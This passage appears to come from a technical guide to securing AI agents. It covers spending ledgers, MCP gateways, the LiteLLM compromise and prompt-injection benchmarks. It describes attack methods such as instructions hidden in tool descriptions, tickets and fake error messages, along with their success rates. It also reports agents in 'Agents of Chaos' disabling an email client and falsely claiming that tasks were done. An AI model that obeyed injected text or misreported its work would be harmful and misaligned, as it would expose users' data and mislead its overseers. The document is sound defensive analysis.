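With ordinary use, the delay hardly matters. With a thief at work, "slightly below" is no protection.

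The bottom row is plausible. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes a customer who saw another $5,000 charged in five minutes while he was still looking for the cause. He said he had set spending caps, but by the time he shut the service down, his card had been charged $10,138, almost all for generating video and images, which his product didn't do. Google at first refused him a refund. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker with an exposed key sent 60,000 requests and ran up charges far above a $1,400 cap.

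A ten-hour delay in billing data is also plausible. In the forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop describes a $14,000 bill and reports that the billing data took ten hours to appear. IT Brief UK notes that some cloud charges take hours to reconcile, although Google intends its newer caps to act on AI services within minutes.

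Attackers can also automate their requests. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an attacker with a stolen cloud credential sent nearly 200,000 requests in an initial two-minute burst. At that rate, an attacker would send nearly a million requests before a cap with a ten-minute delay took effect.

A limit on requests or text tokens per minute doesn't have this problem, because the provider can count requests as they arrive without first working out their cost. If such a limit keeps a key's spending to $1 a minute, a ten-minute delay costs at most $10. Customers should check these limits periodically, because they can rise without anyone asking. Google, for example, moves paying customers to tiers with higher limits as their total spending and account age increase.

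The support team's own ledger doesn't depend on billing data. The software has the price of each call and can add it to the total immediately. It can therefore stop the team's agent on time, even if the provider's cap, which is meant to limit the thief's spending, takes effect late.

### Simultaneous calls and reserved money

A team that counts its own spending can still go over budget if several calls run at once. Suppose the support team's budget is $10 and it has spent $9. Ten sub-agents each want to make a call that costs $0.50. Each one checks whether $9 plus $0.50 fits within $10, finds that it does and goes ahead. The team ends up spending

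$9 + 10 × $0.50 = $14

All ten checks were correct when the software made them. They failed together because none of them took the other nine calls into account.

The remedy is to reserve the money before the call. The software adds the worst-case cost of each call to a running total of reservations, and it does the check and the addition as one step that no other call can interrupt:

```python
with ledger.lock():
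    allowed = spent + reserved + max_cost <= budget
    if allowed:
        reserved += max_cost

if allowed:
    actual_cost = call_model()
    with ledger.lock():
        reserved -= max_cost
        spent += actual_cost
```

| Call | Spent or reserved before the call | Simple check | Check with reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $9.00 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Second | $9.50 | Admitted | Admitted |
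| Third to tenth | $10.00 | Admitted | Refused |
| Total spending | | $14.00 | $10.00 |

If the two admitted calls turn out to cost only $0.20 each, the software releases the other $0.60, and one of the refused calls can be retried. Reservations therefore delay some calls that would have fit within the budget, and this happens more often the further the worst-case cost exceeds the usual cost. If a program crashes in the middle of a call, the software shouldn't simply release the reserved money, because the provider may still charge for the call.

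All the sub-agents in a run have to use the same ledger. Microsoft learned this when it tested two agents, one that did research and one that summarised the findings. They shared a budget of $2, but each kept its own count in memory, starting from zero. Together they could have spent $4, yet every test passed. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger, so the second agent now starts with whatever budget the first has left.

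A shared ledger slows each call slightly because the software has to contact it over the network. By default, Microsoft's system avoids this wait by checking a local copy and updating the shared one after the call. This brings back a version of the original problem, since several processes can spend the same money before their copies agree. That risk may be acceptable if each call costs a cent, but if a call can cost several dollars, the extra wait is clearly worth it. A gateway that all calls pass through is a convenient place to keep the ledger.

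### When a cap shuts the service down

A hard cap on spending can let an attacker shut a service down. If the support service stops working once it has spent $100 in a day, anyone who can make it spend $100 can cause an outage, which may cost the company more than the larger bill would have. A faulty loop can cause the same outage by accident. For this reason, Microsoft treats stopping a run as a last resort.

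The outage can also last a while. According to IT Brief UK, once a Google spending cap takes effect, the service stays blocked until somebody lifts the block by hand. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* adds that service resumes when the next budget period begins, but if a monthly cap is reached on the third of the month, that is still about four weeks away. The cap may not stop all charges, because fixed commitments continue.

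Removing the cap would be worse for most teams. The Mexican company could have survived two days without Gemini more easily than a bill equal to 38 years of its normal spending. It is better to divide the budget so that an attacker can exhaust only part of it. The support team might allow $1 for each run, $10 a day for each user and $100 a day for the whole service. Someone who takes over one user's account can then spend at most $10 a day and lock out only that user.

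These limits don't stop an attacker with ten accounts from using up the whole $100. If the team has 50 users, their separate limits add up to $500, five times what the service can spend, so the money can run out before some users have spent anything. To guarantee service to particular users, the team has to set money aside for them. For instance, it could reserve $60 for its own staff and let everyone else share the remaining $40. An attack through the public chat page could then shut down that page, but the staff could keep working.

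The drawback of the guarantee is that money reserved for staff sits unused on their quiet days while customers on the public page are turned away. Separate keys also help if one is stolen. If the public page and the staff's agent have different keys, each with its own cap at the provider, the team can revoke the stolen key without interrupting the other service. With Google, this may require separate projects, because Google Cloud ties each spending cap to a single project.

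User budgets also have a gap specific to agents, because a customer without an account can use up a user's budget. If a customer writes a ticket that sends the agent into a loop, the ledger charges the loop to the trainee who asked for the summary, since the agent is working for her. The $1 limit on each run prevents a single summary from using up her $10, but every new attempt to summarise the same tickets costs her another dollar. The software should therefore record which tickets were in the context when a run hit its limit, and set them aside for a person to read before the agent tries again.

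## Gateways between agents and tools

Credential brokers, spending ledgers and permission rules work only on calls that pass through them. With a gateway, a team can put all three in one place.

### Model gateways and tool gateways

A model gateway sits between the host and the model provider. It receives the whole context on every pass, so it can count text tokens, search for secrets and keep the provider's API key away from the agent. But it receives a tool call only as text the model has written, before the host runs the tool.

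A tool gateway sits between the MCP client and the MCP servers. It receives the arguments and result of each call and can block the call, but it doesn't receive the conversation that led to it. If instructions in a malicious ticket cause our support agent to look up another customer's address, the gateway receives an ordinary search request, with nothing to show that the user only wanted a summary of the week.

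Some gateways handle both model traffic and tool calls. LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* recommends a single gateway for models, tools and other agents, with shared keys, rate limits and a usage dashboard. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* also describes handling tool calls with the features the product offers for model traffic. With a combined gateway, a team can see the cost of a run's text tokens and paid searches together.

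### One tool call, step by step

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway that a large company runs in front of dozens of MCP servers. Previously, each team had set up its own authentication. Some servers used full OAuth, some shared one API key among all callers, and some had no authentication at all. If our trainee's ticket search went through a similar gateway, with a budget check added, it might go like this:

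1. **Identification.** The trainee signs in through her employer's login service. The gateway keeps her access token and gives her client only an opaque identifier. On each call, it uses the identifier to find the token, and renews the token if it has expired.
2. **Policy check.** The gateway checks whether she may use the search tool. For a riskier tool, it could wait for a person to approve the call, as the proxy in *Mandato* (2026) does.
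3. **Credential attachment.** The gateway adds the credential that the ticketing service expects, as a broker would.
4. **Budget check.** It reserves the most that the search could cost, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.
5. **Forwarding.** It sends the call to the ticket server.
6. **Response inspection.** It removes any credentials from the result, and may look for injected instructions.
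7. **Logging.** It records the user, the agent, the tool, the decision and the cost.

The gateway can start the log entry before it forwards the call. The design in *Bounded Agents* (2026) refuses any action it can't record, so an attacker can't hide an action by disabling the log. But a log failure also stops every agent.

Identification can slow calls down if the gateway checks the token with the login service every time. Caching the result for a while can save time, but Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, points out that this delays revocation. With a 60-second cache, a revoked token may keep working for up to 60 seconds.

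The third step is risky when a whole team reaches a service through one shared account. If the gateway attached that account's credential for anyone who could reach the tool, a trainee would get all of the account's privileges. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe therefore checks that the user may act through the shared account before attaching the credential, and it logs both identities. This partly solves the problem of a broker that can't distinguish a trainee from a manager. The gateway can give them different tools, but the ticketing service receives both users' requests under the same account, so it can't restrict tickets by user.

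If the service accepts separate access tokens, a token can name both the person and the agent. With invented names, the relevant part looks like this:

```json
{ "sub": "trainee", "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } }
```

The first name is the user's and the second is the agent's. Each handover of work from one agent to another adds a level, so the log shows the whole chain. Kumar and colleagues report that when they were asked in a security review what every agent had done for every user in the past month, they could answer with one query.

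### Headers that a gateway can read

Before July 2026, the tool's name appeared only in the body of an MCP request, so a gateway had to decrypt and parse the whole body before it could apply a rule to a particular tool. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each tenant (a customer organisation) to ten database queries a minute and block queries in one region from test machines. Teams mostly didn't write such rules because enforcing them was too hard.

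The July revision requires clients to copy the request type into an `Mcp-Method` header and the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`. A server can also mark an argument, such as a region, for the client to copy into a separate header. Ordinary network equipment can then count or block requests using these headers.

The request now contains the same information twice, so a client could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. The table shows what happens if the gateway reads only the headers and allows searches but not deletions.

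| Protocol version in the request | Tool in the header | Tool in the body | Gateway | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Search | Search | Allows | Searches |
| July 2026 | Search | Delete | Allows | Rejects the mismatch |
| November 2025 | Search | Delete | Allows, unless it checks the version | May delete the ticket |

Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2243* (2026), the proposal that introduced the headers, advises gateways to close the gap in the last row by rejecting requests from versions without the comparison rule. Körbächer suggests sending those requests to a gateway that reads the body instead. Even with new versions, the gateway relies on the server to make the comparison. A team that connects to servers it didn't write would be safer with a gateway that also reads the body.

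A matching header also doesn't prove who is calling. One of the proposal's examples copies a tenant's identifier from the tool's arguments into a header. The model writes those arguments, so an injected instruction could make it supply another tenant's identifier. A gateway that enforces per-tenant limits should therefore identify the tenant from the verified access token.

Headers can't safely carry every character, so the client encodes values that contain accented letters. A gateway that doesn't decode these values will fail to apply a rule about São Paulo, without giving any error.

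### Linking records across systems

If the trainee's search returns the wrong customer's tickets, the explanation may be spread across the logs of the host, the gateway, the ticket server and the ticketing company's systems. The July revision also standardizes the names of three fields, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which come from an existing web standard for tracing requests across systems. According to Model Context Protocol, an operator can see a tool call and everything it triggers as a single tree if each system passes the fields on.

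The fields are in `_meta`, inside the body, so a gateway that reads only headers will miss them. The client supplies the fields, so they help investigators match records but don't prove who made a call.

### SAMOS and the memory of a session

A gateway that checks each call separately would have allowed the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the developer had permitted every call in it. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a system whose gateway records how confidential the data in a session has been.

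The tool's developer or the administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. Each label is either "high" or "low". Optional labels list the network addresses, folders, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool needs. The first tool call sets the session's level, and later calls update it. The gateway compares each new call with the session's level and blocks any combination that the administrator's policy forbids.

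In the GitHub case, the policy forbids reading private data in a session that has read public data:

| What the agent tries to do | Label | Session's level beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the issues in the public project | Low | None | Allowed, and the level becomes low |
| Read a file in the private project, as the malicious issue instructs | High | Low | Blocked |

The agent never obtains private data that it could publish. An administrator can also restrict flows in the other direction, for example by allowing data from a highly confidential tool to go to a less confidential one only if the second tool has no access to files or the network.

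The GitHub policy would also block legitimate work, such as fixing a public issue using code from a private project. For tasks that combine public and private projects, Ntousakis suggests a second agent with its own session. The labels are also awkward because GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private projects. The tool's developer would have to make it report each project's confidentiality, or split it into two tools and rely on the model to choose the right one.

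Someone has to write all the labels by hand, and SAMOS relies on the tools behaving as described. The thesis works through the GitHub case but doesn't measure how many attacks SAMOS stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

Two levels also seem too few for our support team. In the GitHub case, "low" covers both public and untrustworthy text, but a ticket is confidential, yet untrustworthy because a stranger wrote it. If the team labels the ticket search "high", a malicious ticket leaves the session at "high", and the agent can still read other customers' tickets. A separate label for trustworthiness would help.

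SAMOS also depends on a reliable definition of a session. It starts a new record each time a client connects, so a host that opened a new session for every tool call, as ChatGPT once did, would have erased the record after each call. MCP removed its sessions two months after the thesis, so a gateway now needs another way to tell which calls belong to one task. If several copies of the gateway handle the calls, they must all use the same record. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that synchronises session state between its copies.

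### Two open-source gateways

LiteLLM and agentgateway are both open source, and their documentation describes similar controls. The LiteLLM entries come mainly from LiteLLM's *Gateway Auth Reference*, *MCP Permission Management* and *MCP Server Usage*, and the agentgateway entries from its *Security* and related pages.

| | LiteLLM | agentgateway |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Callers present a "virtual key" that the gateway recognises | Callers present an API key or a signed token from a login service, among other methods |
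| Secrets | The administrator registers each tool server with the authentication it needs | The gateway attaches its own credential, or exchanges the caller's for one meant for that service |
| Budgets | Cost tracking for each tool call, and rate limits shared with model calls | Rate limits for one copy of the gateway or across all copies |
| Isolation | Each caller sees only the tools that its key, team and organisation allow | Rules decide which tools a client can use, based on facts in its signed token |

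LiteLLM normally combines permissions by taking the most restrictive. If a key allows the ticket and chat servers but the team allows only the ticket server, the caller can use only the ticket server. Access groups are an exception that an administrator could easily overlook. An access group attached to a key adds servers to those that the key and team already allow, though the organisation's limit still applies.

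When agentgateway exchanges the caller's credential, the ticketing service can apply each user's permissions, which it couldn't do with a shared account. For both products, the table describes isolation between tools, so each tool server still has to keep its users' data separate.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, tested these two gateways and five others with their default settings. Four of the seven, including LiteLLM and agentgateway, give the model a full list of tools. The other three give it a few tools for finding the rest. The researchers used 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel, 150 attacks through the user's prompt, and 150 indirect attacks through tools or the data they return. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

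| Gateway | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| LiteLLM | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Average of the four with a full list | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of the three with search | 85.1% | 30.9% |

The results for LiteLLM and agentgateway differ by one attack out of 150. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences like this one mean little. The gateways with search did better because malicious tool descriptions reached the model less often, but they did no better against instructions hidden in the data that legitimate tools returned. Neither design would therefore protect our support agent from a malicious ticket, at least with the default settings.

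A low attack success rate can also be misleading. With the weaker GPT-5.1, one gateway let only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeed, partly because its agent was often too confused to carry out the attacker's instructions. The agent completed just 23.3% of the ordinary tasks.

Listing every tool also raises the cost. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,500 irrelevant tools, gateways that listed every tool used an average of 233,300 text tokens per turn, compared with 12,600 for gateways with search. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, that is about 47 cents per turn instead of 2.5 cents, before any caching discount.

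### Central enforcement and checks in each server

If each server handles its own authentication, somebody has to contact every server's team to end an employee's access when she leaves the company. With a gateway, an administrator can end it once for all servers. Kumar and colleagues add that a gateway requires one registration with the login service instead of one per server, and produces one log instead of many. They base these claims on their own experience rather than measurements, and report that the hardest part was persuading every team to use the gateway.

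Dhamsania (2026) adds in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that a gateway can store each tool's definition and raise an alert if that definition changes. This could have caught the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, which replaced its harmless instructions after its second use. Dhamsania thinks checks in the server are enough for a single internal tool, but recommends a gateway for more than a handful of servers.

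A gateway can't replace the server's own checks. To control which tickets the trainee may read, it would need a copy of every ticket's permissions, and that copy would soon be out of date. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the gateway control whether a person may use a tool, and the system behind the tool control which data that person may see. Their servers also verify the token that the gateway issues, so they don't accept a request from elsewhere just because it reaches them. This division seems right, except where a shared account hides the user from the system behind the tool, because then only the gateway's check takes the user into account.

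### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway gathers keys and logs that would otherwise be spread over many systems, so an attacker who breaks into it can gain a great deal. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM itself. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and a later account by its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe the likely sequence:

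1. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without fixing its version, and so picked up a compromised copy.
2. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases, which were in environment variables.
3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers began uploading two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public library of Python packages.
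4. The malicious code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.
5. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also reports that the publishing credential leaked through Trivy. It adds that the malicious code ran on installation, so developers could lose secrets without starting the gateway. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other packages, including tools for building agents, install it automatically.

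The official container image was safe because it pins the version of every package it uses. LiteLLM's hosted service and copies installed from source were also unaffected. LiteLLM told everyone else who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected machine.

The company has since started separating its build steps, pinning its tools to specific versions and replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of other packages.

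The LiteLLM incident only partly supports the case against gateways. Attackers could do the same to any popular package, and this attack also reached people who used LiteLLM only as a software library. But a machine that runs a gateway is likely to hold keys for many services, so the same malicious code can steal more from it.

### Flaws in gateway software

A month later, an advisory revealed a flaw in how LiteLLM checked callers' keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the software put the caller's key into the text of a database query instead of passing it separately, which made SQL injection possible. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an attacker without an account could read and perhaps change the gateway's database, and so gain access to the credentials the gateway manages. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

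The flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and is fixed in 1.83.7. After the March compromise, LiteLLM had recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe, then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 did not contain the malicious code, but they had this flaw. Waiting before installing updates better protects a team against malicious releases but leaves it exposed to known flaws for longer. It makes sense to delay routine updates and install security fixes quickly.

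Other gateways have had similar problems. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 2 September 2026 describes a flaw in the company's MCP gateway, ContextForge, that let any user with developer privileges read the server's cryptographic keys and database credentials and use them to forge an administrator's access token. Version 1.0.8 fixes the flaw, but IBM also tells customers to replace five secrets. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) records that agentgateway did not clean the values in a tool call before turning it into an ordinary web request.

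Despite these cases, a team may still be safer with a gateway, since the alternative is often API keys in plain-text files on many machines. For a team with one or two tool servers, though, a gateway adds another program to attack and may bring little benefit. A larger team can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by giving it short-lived credentials with narrow scopes, keeping secrets out of its logs, and running separate gateways for departments that don't need each other's tools.

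### What a gateway cannot see

Our support team's chat server runs locally, so a gateway in front of the ticket server could monitor the agent fetching the tickets but not posting the summary, the step that could expose private details. The team could have the gateway run the chat server instead, since LiteLLM's *MCP Overview* lists this kind of local connection as supported. That wouldn't cover a coding agent's built-in tools, which can read files and run commands without using MCP.

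An agent can also bypass the gateway by connecting to a service directly. If a ticketing API key is still in an old configuration file, the agent can use it to search tickets without any of the gateway's checks. *Mandato* prevents this by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which identifies itself with a certificate. A team can do this with servers it runs, but public services will usually accept a valid key from anywhere. For those services, the team has to keep the only copy of the key in the gateway and block the agent's sandbox from contacting the service directly.

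The gateway also cannot track data after it reaches a tool server. It can record that the agent sent a customer's address to a survey company's server, but not whether that server then stored the address, leaked it or passed it to someone else.

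## Published stress tests

Gateways and brokers limit what an agent can do, but a team also needs to know how the agent behaves within those limits when it reads a hostile ticket or runs into an obstacle. Researchers test this by planting hazards in an agent's tasks and counting how often it goes wrong.

### How researchers build a test

Suppose we want to know whether a malicious ticket can make our support agent reveal a customer's address. The test needs four parts:

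1. A legitimate task. The agent has to summarise the week's tickets and post the summary to the team channel.
2. A planted hazard. One ticket contains an instruction to include another customer's address.
3. A success criterion for the attack. The address is invented and unique, so a program can search the posted message for it.
4. A separate measure of useful work. A second check counts how many of the ordinary tickets the summary covers.

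| | Address stays out | Address gets posted |
|---|---|---|
| Good summary | What the team wants | The attack succeeds and the work looks normal |
| Poor or missing summary | Safe but useless | The attack succeeds and the work suffers too |

The fourth part is easy to leave out, but without it an agent that posts nothing gets a perfect score. The confused agent in the gateway tests by Zheng and colleagues looked safer than it was for a similar reason. Researchers also need some runs without the hazard to learn how often the agent fails at the task anyway.

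The result can depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. An agent might try to post the address and be stopped by a permission, or post it and then tell the user. Some tests count these cases as successful attacks and others don't, so a 5% rate in one test may reflect worse behaviour than a 20% rate in another.

### MCP Security Bench

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent connects to a malicious MCP server. They took 304 ordinary tools from 25 servers and wrote 65 user tasks in ten domains, such as travel, academic search and IT development. They altered the tools according to fixed rules to make 405 attack tools, and wrote six attacker goals, such as stopping a running program or changing stored data. Combining tasks, tools and goals gave 2,000 attack instances.

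The tools actually run, in a workspace that contains files worth attacking. After each run, a program checks the workspace for whether the attack achieved its goal, and checks the log for whether the agent called the tools that the user's task required. The second check is rather lenient, because an agent can call the right tool and still write a bad answer.

The benchmark has 12 categories of attack. Five use a single method:

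| Method | Average success, ten models | Success against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| An input field that asks for information the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| A tool result that pretends to come from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| A fake error message that contains an instruction | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| An instruction in data that an honest tool retrieves | 20.0% | 30.0% |

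The other seven categories combine methods. Most of them add a trick to make the agent choose the malicious tool, such as a name that resembles an ordinary tool's. Across all 12 categories, the attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average.

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a malicious tool's reply, but it filled in the unnecessary field nearly every time. In the paper's example, that field asks for the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. An agent might be more careful with a field that asked for a password. Without the three categories that use an unnecessary field, GPT-5's average falls from 37% to 21%.

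The category in the last row is the closest to our malicious ticket, but its scores are among the least certain. Every model's score in that category is a multiple of 5%, which suggests each model may have faced as few as 20 tests.

Zhang and colleagues combine security and useful work in a score they call net resilient performance:

net resilient performance = share of tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

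For GPT-5, this is 84.3% × (1 − 37.2%), or about 53%. The full results cover ten models, although the paper's introduction gives the number as nine.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.9% | 86.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 51.2% | 27.0% |
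| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6% | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 84.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 32.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.1% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.4% | 37.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 34.1% | 27.4% |

The combined score is useful for a first ranking, but models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same score, although attacks succeeded 61% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1 and 47% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. That gap would matter much more for an agent that handles payroll than for one that looks up museum opening hours.

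The researchers added a defence, a small model trained to detect and block risky tool calls. Average attack success fell from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the separate measure of useful work showed that the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. As a result, the average combined score rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and GPT-5's combined score fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

A score also depends on the model's host application. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a different benchmark with a similar name, tried 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor. Some worked on all three, while the success of others varied considerably between hosts. A team therefore can't assume that its own agent will match its model's published score.

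### A public attack competition

People paid to break an agent will try attacks that a fixed list doesn't contain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't all attack a famous one.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. The attacker, who controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox, has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

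In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the tool calls for the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment.

| | Number | Successes as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Attempts that participants submitted for judging | 67,634 | 12.8% |
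| Successful attacks | 8,648 | |

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers calculated these rates from all attempts, including those that participants abandoned after reading the agent's reply.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because where concealment was required, a harmful action did not count if the agent mentioned it to the user, and by then a payment may already have gone through.

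Many attacks worked on more than one model. Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on the others in 44 to 81% of cases, and some general strategies succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But attacks that beat a weak model may not work on others. The organisers published 95 successful attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, and none of them worked on any closed model.

The transfer rates may be too high, because participants who found a method that worked on one model could adapt it for others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar transfer in an earlier competition and warns that different AI systems could fail together. A company that uses a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it would if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated.

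### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at using tools and following instructions, including an attacker's. Their table broadly supports this, with a correlation of 0.81 between attack success and tasks completed across the ten models.

Part of that correlation comes from the way the test works. The agent has to make the right tool calls to stop a program or change a file, so a model that is bad at tool calls fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The low attack rate for Llama 3.1 8B is probably due more to poor tool use than to caution.

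GPT-5 fits the theory poorly because it completed more tasks than GPT-4o-mini, yet attacks on it succeeded much less often. Capability and robustness were also only weakly correlated in the public competition.

Tests of newer models count against a general rule that vulnerability rises with capability. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's June 2026 system card, attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was also more capable, scoring 29.3% on a hard coding benchmark against 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The resistance to indirect injection that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol is also hard to reconcile with such a rule. In the tests by Mellafe Zuvic, cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action about three times as often as flagship models.

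The comparison is imperfect because two of these three results come from the models' developers and none comes from a rerun of MCP Security Bench. The most likely explanation is that capability and resistance to attack are separate. A more capable model can do more of what an attacker wants, but its developer can also train it to refuse more often, and by late 2026 that training seems to have outweighed the added capability in the strongest models. When these models do fail, they can still do more with their access than weaker models can.

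### Fixed and adaptive attacks

MCP Security Bench uses the same attacks on every model, so its results are easy to compare, and a team can rerun the test after each software update to see whether anything has become worse. However, developers can train on the published attacks or filter out their wording. GPT-5's 0.3% for tool results that impersonate the user measures its resistance to one wording of such a message, and an attacker could use another.

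In an adaptive test, the attacker sees each failure and revises the next attempt. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. Their own competition was also adaptive, since participants could try repeatedly before submitting. They plan to repeat it with new scenarios and current models, and have kept most of the successful attacks private so that the benchmark stays useful for longer.

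The result of an adaptive attack depends on how hard the attacker tried, so it means little without the number of attempts. The Fable 5 figure came from tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. A skilled attacker with a week might do better than that, and a less motivated one with only an afternoon would probably do worse. In the competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

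### Why a low rate can still mean frequent failures

Suppose each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of manipulating our agent, and an attacker sends 200 of them. If the attempts are independent, all 200 fail with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The attacker can expect two successes on average. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success for other rates, including the lowest and highest in the competition:

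| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A developer who reports zero successes in 300 independent attempts still can't confidently exclude a true success rate of 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 300 fail. A 1% rate is also the one that gives our attacker an 87% chance of success.

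The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends the same text 200 times probably isn't making 200 independent attempts, because an agent that ignored it the first time will usually ignore it again. The average can also hide differences between targets. If one agent in ten is carelessly configured and fails against 10% of attacks, while the other nine never fail, the average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen agent has only about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts. Each carelessly configured agent would fail about 20 times. When targets differ like this and each one's rate stays fixed, 87% is too high for a typical target and too low for the weak ones.

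Learning raises the figure. If the attacker's success rate rises from 1% to 2% halfway through, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%. Someone who starts with an attack that already works on a similar model could succeed almost immediately. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient. That doesn't show that one person's attempts are independent, because the total includes attempts by both beginners and experts.

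An attacker can file 200 tickets for almost nothing, so the sensible response for our support team is to limit how many tickets from one new customer the agent reads in a day and set the rest aside for a person. A limit of ten would cut the 87% to about 10% for an attacker with one account, but it wouldn't do much against an attacker with 20 accounts.

### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks usually give an agent one task and then reset everything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents run for two weeks with persistent memory, working email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, some in good faith and some trying to break them. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

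Each agent ran OpenClaw on its own virtual machine and had one human owner who configured and controlled it. Other people could reach the agent through Discord and email. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. This arrangement was far more permissive than a careful company would choose, but close to what an enthusiast might set up at home.

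Shapira and colleagues describe 11 failures. One concerns the disclosure of sensitive information. In another, a dispute over confidentiality led an agent to disable its email client because it had no tool for deleting messages. It did not properly verify that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, and some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A team that asks an agent to remove a leaked password should therefore check the file itself.

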